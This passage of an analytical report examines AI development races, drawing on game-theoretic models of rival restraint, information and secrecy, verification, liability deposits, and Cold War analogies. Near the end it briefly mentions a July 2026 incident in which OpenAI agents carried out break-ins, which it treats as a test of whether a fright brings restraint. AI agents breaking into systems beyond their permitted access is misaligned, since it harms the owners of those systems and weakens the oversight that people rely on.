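The proof assumes that only the least careful developer matters. If each careless developer adds its own danger, a company that tightens its restrictions does make things somewhat safer. Polborn also notes that if racing is expensive, developers who value winning much less than the rest may choose to stay behind. A careless developer also has to be capable enough to matter. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on risky technology races between states, a laggard that is not very capable doesn't use the risky technology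 unless it catches up with the leader. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model seven weeks after Meta's October release is slight evidence that a careful company needn't always match the boldest one.

### How a little doubt spreads

If one racer is enough to spoil joint restraint, a company has to trust all of its rivals. Suppose it has four, each equally likely to hold back and choosing independently, and it will hold back only if it thinks the chance that all four will do so is above 35 per cent. It then has to think each rival is more than about 77 per cent likely to hold back.

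| Trust in each rival | Chance that one rival restrains | Chance that all four restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 70% | 24% |

With one rival, the company's trust can fall from 90 to 70 per cent and it will still restrain itself. With four, the same fall in its trust in each rival cuts the chance that all of them hold back from 66 to 24 per cent, and the company races. It can tolerate reckless displays from two of the four, because if these cut its trust in those two to 70 per cent, the chance that all four hold back is still 40 per cent. A third display lowers that chance to 31 per cent.

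This assumes that one racer does as much harm as several. If the company would still gain by holding back while one rival races, it needs only at least three of its four rivals to hold back too, and even at 70 per cent trust in each, the chance of that is 65 per cent. The rivals' choices also aren't independent. Companies that read the same news and obey the same laws will tend to hold back together or race together, so joint restraint is more likely than the table suggests, but one scare can damage trust in all of them.

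In Polborn's model, by contrast, more rivals make everyone less reckless, at least when the developer most eager to win values winning no more than avoiding a catastrophe. With five competitors, cutting one more corner is less likely to win the race than it is with two. The two results are compatible because Polborn's developers know each other's preferences and can predict what the others will do. Extra rivals reduce the temptation to race, but they also make it harder to be sure that nobody will.

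### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

Doubt about rivals does much to undermine restraint. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that more information about them can remedy this, but can also make a race more dangerous.

In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Whatever a state spends on safety reduces its performance by the same amount, and only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster. The other important quantities are enmity, or how bad it is to see the rival succeed, and decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead wins.

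In the extreme case, any lead guarantees victory and each state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. If both states know exactly how capable the other is, the laggard invests nothing in safety and the leader invests only as much as it can without losing its lead. If that lead is 90 per cent of what full safety requires, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, and if it is 30 per cent, the chance is 70 per cent. So information about capabilities reduces the danger if it shows that the rivals are far apart and increases it if it shows that they are close.

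When each state knows only its own capability, strong states can be careful while weak ones take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing every state's capability is more dangerous than this only when small leads are decisive. In their main illustration, the two are equally dangerous when a performance lead a tenth as large as the performance given up for full safety wins about 65 per cent of the time. States that don't even know their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

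They illustrate the effect of secrecy with one of Khrushchev's bluffs. In October 1957 he said Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". They say he hoped the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind, stay out of the race and give way on foreign policy. But he hadn't shown the Americans any missiles, and the US Air Force, which expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959, pressed for speed. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

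Fear of being behind may explain how the race started, but not why it continued. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had found out that it was ahead.

The launch of Sputnik in the same month shows what happens when rivals find out that they are close. The United States, which had let its satellite project drift, launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 and set off no race. Most countries that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know that they couldn't catch up with the nuclear powers and don't try. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

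They conclude that with a new technology, openness is safer early on, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy is safer near the end. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress adds to the danger if it makes states believe that a small lead will decide the outcome.

### What could take the advantage away?

Verification does most to stop the least careful developer from setting the pace, because it lets the others see whether anyone is racing. Suppose a company thinks each of its four rivals is 70 per cent likely to be restraining itself, and that inspectors would catch a cheat one time in three and never accuse an honest company. If all four rivals pass inspection, the chance that all of them are restraining themselves rises from 24 to 37 per cent, just enough for the company to hold back. If inspectors caught four cheats in five, the chance would be 72 per cent. Inspections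 also make it matter less that developers can't trust what others say about their fears, but they don't affect who gets promoted.

*Against racing to AGI* suggests that this is feasible, since the most advanced AI may continue to need very large computing clusters, which are hard to hide. Better algorithms could change that. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reached a high level with far less computing power than its competitors, as evidence that a shortage of hardware and money need not keep a developer out.

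Verification also has to be quick. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Both gain from the pause, but each could gain more by advancing in secret. When the two are level, the cheated side has less time to respond, so the pause lasts only if cheating can be detected and answered before the cheater pulls ahead. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument, inspectors would do better to report whether each side is keeping to the limits than to publish how close the two are.

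Companies can admit fear more easily if they promise to hold back on the condition that others do too. A company that says "we are frightened and will stop if you stop" hasn't told its rivals that it would stop alone. Two such promises are also compatible, unlike two promises to race, so neither side has to hurry to promise first. Something like this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on outside evaluators, though doing so involved little sacrifice. A conditional promise doesn't stop a rival who means to race regardless, and if it requires every rival to hold back, one such rival is enough to void it. A promise that allowed for one defector would be more robust.

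**Outside enforcement** can do more. If the four rivals are all companies in one country, a law replaces four gambles with one, on whether the government will enforce it. A contract that obliges a company to race has little force if the law forbids racing, and a fearless chief executive matters less if the decision isn't his. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that if only cautious actors stop, others will carry on, and that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country and suppress AI development elsewhere. But no higher authority can enforce the agreement on the United States and China. Each would have to enforce it on the other, perhaps by threatening sabotage, and that threat has the problems described earlier.

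Sharing the prize gives developers less reason to commit early or cut corners. In Polborn's model, *a* can also describe how unequally the developers divide the benefits, and with two developers the chance of catastrophe falls from 42 to 7 per cent as *a* falls from 30 to 3. But Tan's formulas show that the shares would have to be nearly equal to stop players from rushing into deployments that leave the two worse off together. In the earlier example, where a system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and each side loses 10 in a catastrophe, the two players together gain from deployment only if the prize is worth more than 2.33, but each will rush to deploy first if it is worth more than 0.11. Giving the loser a fifth of the prize raises the threshold for rushing only to 0.19. To raise it to 2.33, the loser must get 48 per cent.

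Rivals may not need to share the dangerous technology itself. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The pact is self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping to it. But if being ahead is very valuable, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

Liability can make statements about risk more honest. Suppose a company must put down a deposit of 5 points, which it loses if its system proves unsafe. If it really thinks the danger is 1 per cent, it expects to lose 0.05 points. If it privately thinks the danger is 20 per cent, it expects to lose a whole point and should be far less willing to go ahead. Investors who stood to lose the deposit might also want a more cautious chief executive.

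Liability would also slow the players in Tan's model, because only the leader risks the deposit. A deposit of 5 raises the prize at which they rush from 0.11 to 0.67, and a deposit of 20, twice each player's loss in the catastrophe, raises it to 2.33. Tan admits that nobody could post that much if the catastrophe were global ruin. His formula charges the deposit only if the system is unsafe, but since no court may be left to collect it after a catastrophe, he wants the company to forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. The deterrent would then depend on how reliable the certificate is. A company that expects to dominate the world by winning may also regard the deposit as a reasonable price.

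### Can shared fear steady rivals?

On one reading of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow avoided nuclear war because each knew it would ruin them both and knew that the other knew it. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who argued in 1985 that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake. A pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

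*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes how this restraint might look between two AI companies. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of it. In what the paper calls pacing, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe point, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. When the companies are level, both pause if they are not too far beyond the safe point and race if they are further out. Under the model's assumptions, each extra step beyond the safe point adds no more danger than the last, so a company that has already gone a long way has less to gain by stopping. Shared fear therefore works best before the companies have gone far beyond the safe point.

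Tan doubts that the nuclear precedent applies to AI, because a worse disaster deters a nuclear first strike but not a rush to deploy AI. If a first strike had a 50 per cent chance of disarming the enemy and otherwise brought retaliation that lost the attacker 10 points, the attacker would need a prize of about 10 to justify striking. If it stood to lose 100 points, it would need a prize of about 100. In his AI race, the prize needed to justify deploying stays at 0.11 however bad the disaster is. But that result assumes that the rival will deploy, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a bad enough catastrophe makes a state pause even if its rival keeps racing.

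A fright might also bring rivals together, as when the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical story in which a "warning shot" from AI persuades governments to limit the size of new training runs. Tan predicts that a limited disaster would change little, because the winner would still take everything. The OpenAI agents' break-ins of July 2026 were a very mild test of whether a fright brings restraint. Pauses, a petition and a diplomatic channel for AI incidents followed, but no binding limit on the race.

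Even on the hopeful reading, shared fear in the Cold War mostly stopped the two sides from *using* their weapons. Both sides kept building more, and the American missile force grew 25-fold in the four years after Washington learned that it was ahead. Both countries could survive this buildup because a missile in its silo is fairly safe. An advanced AI system may be dangerous as soon as it exists, so fear would also have to stop rivals from building one.
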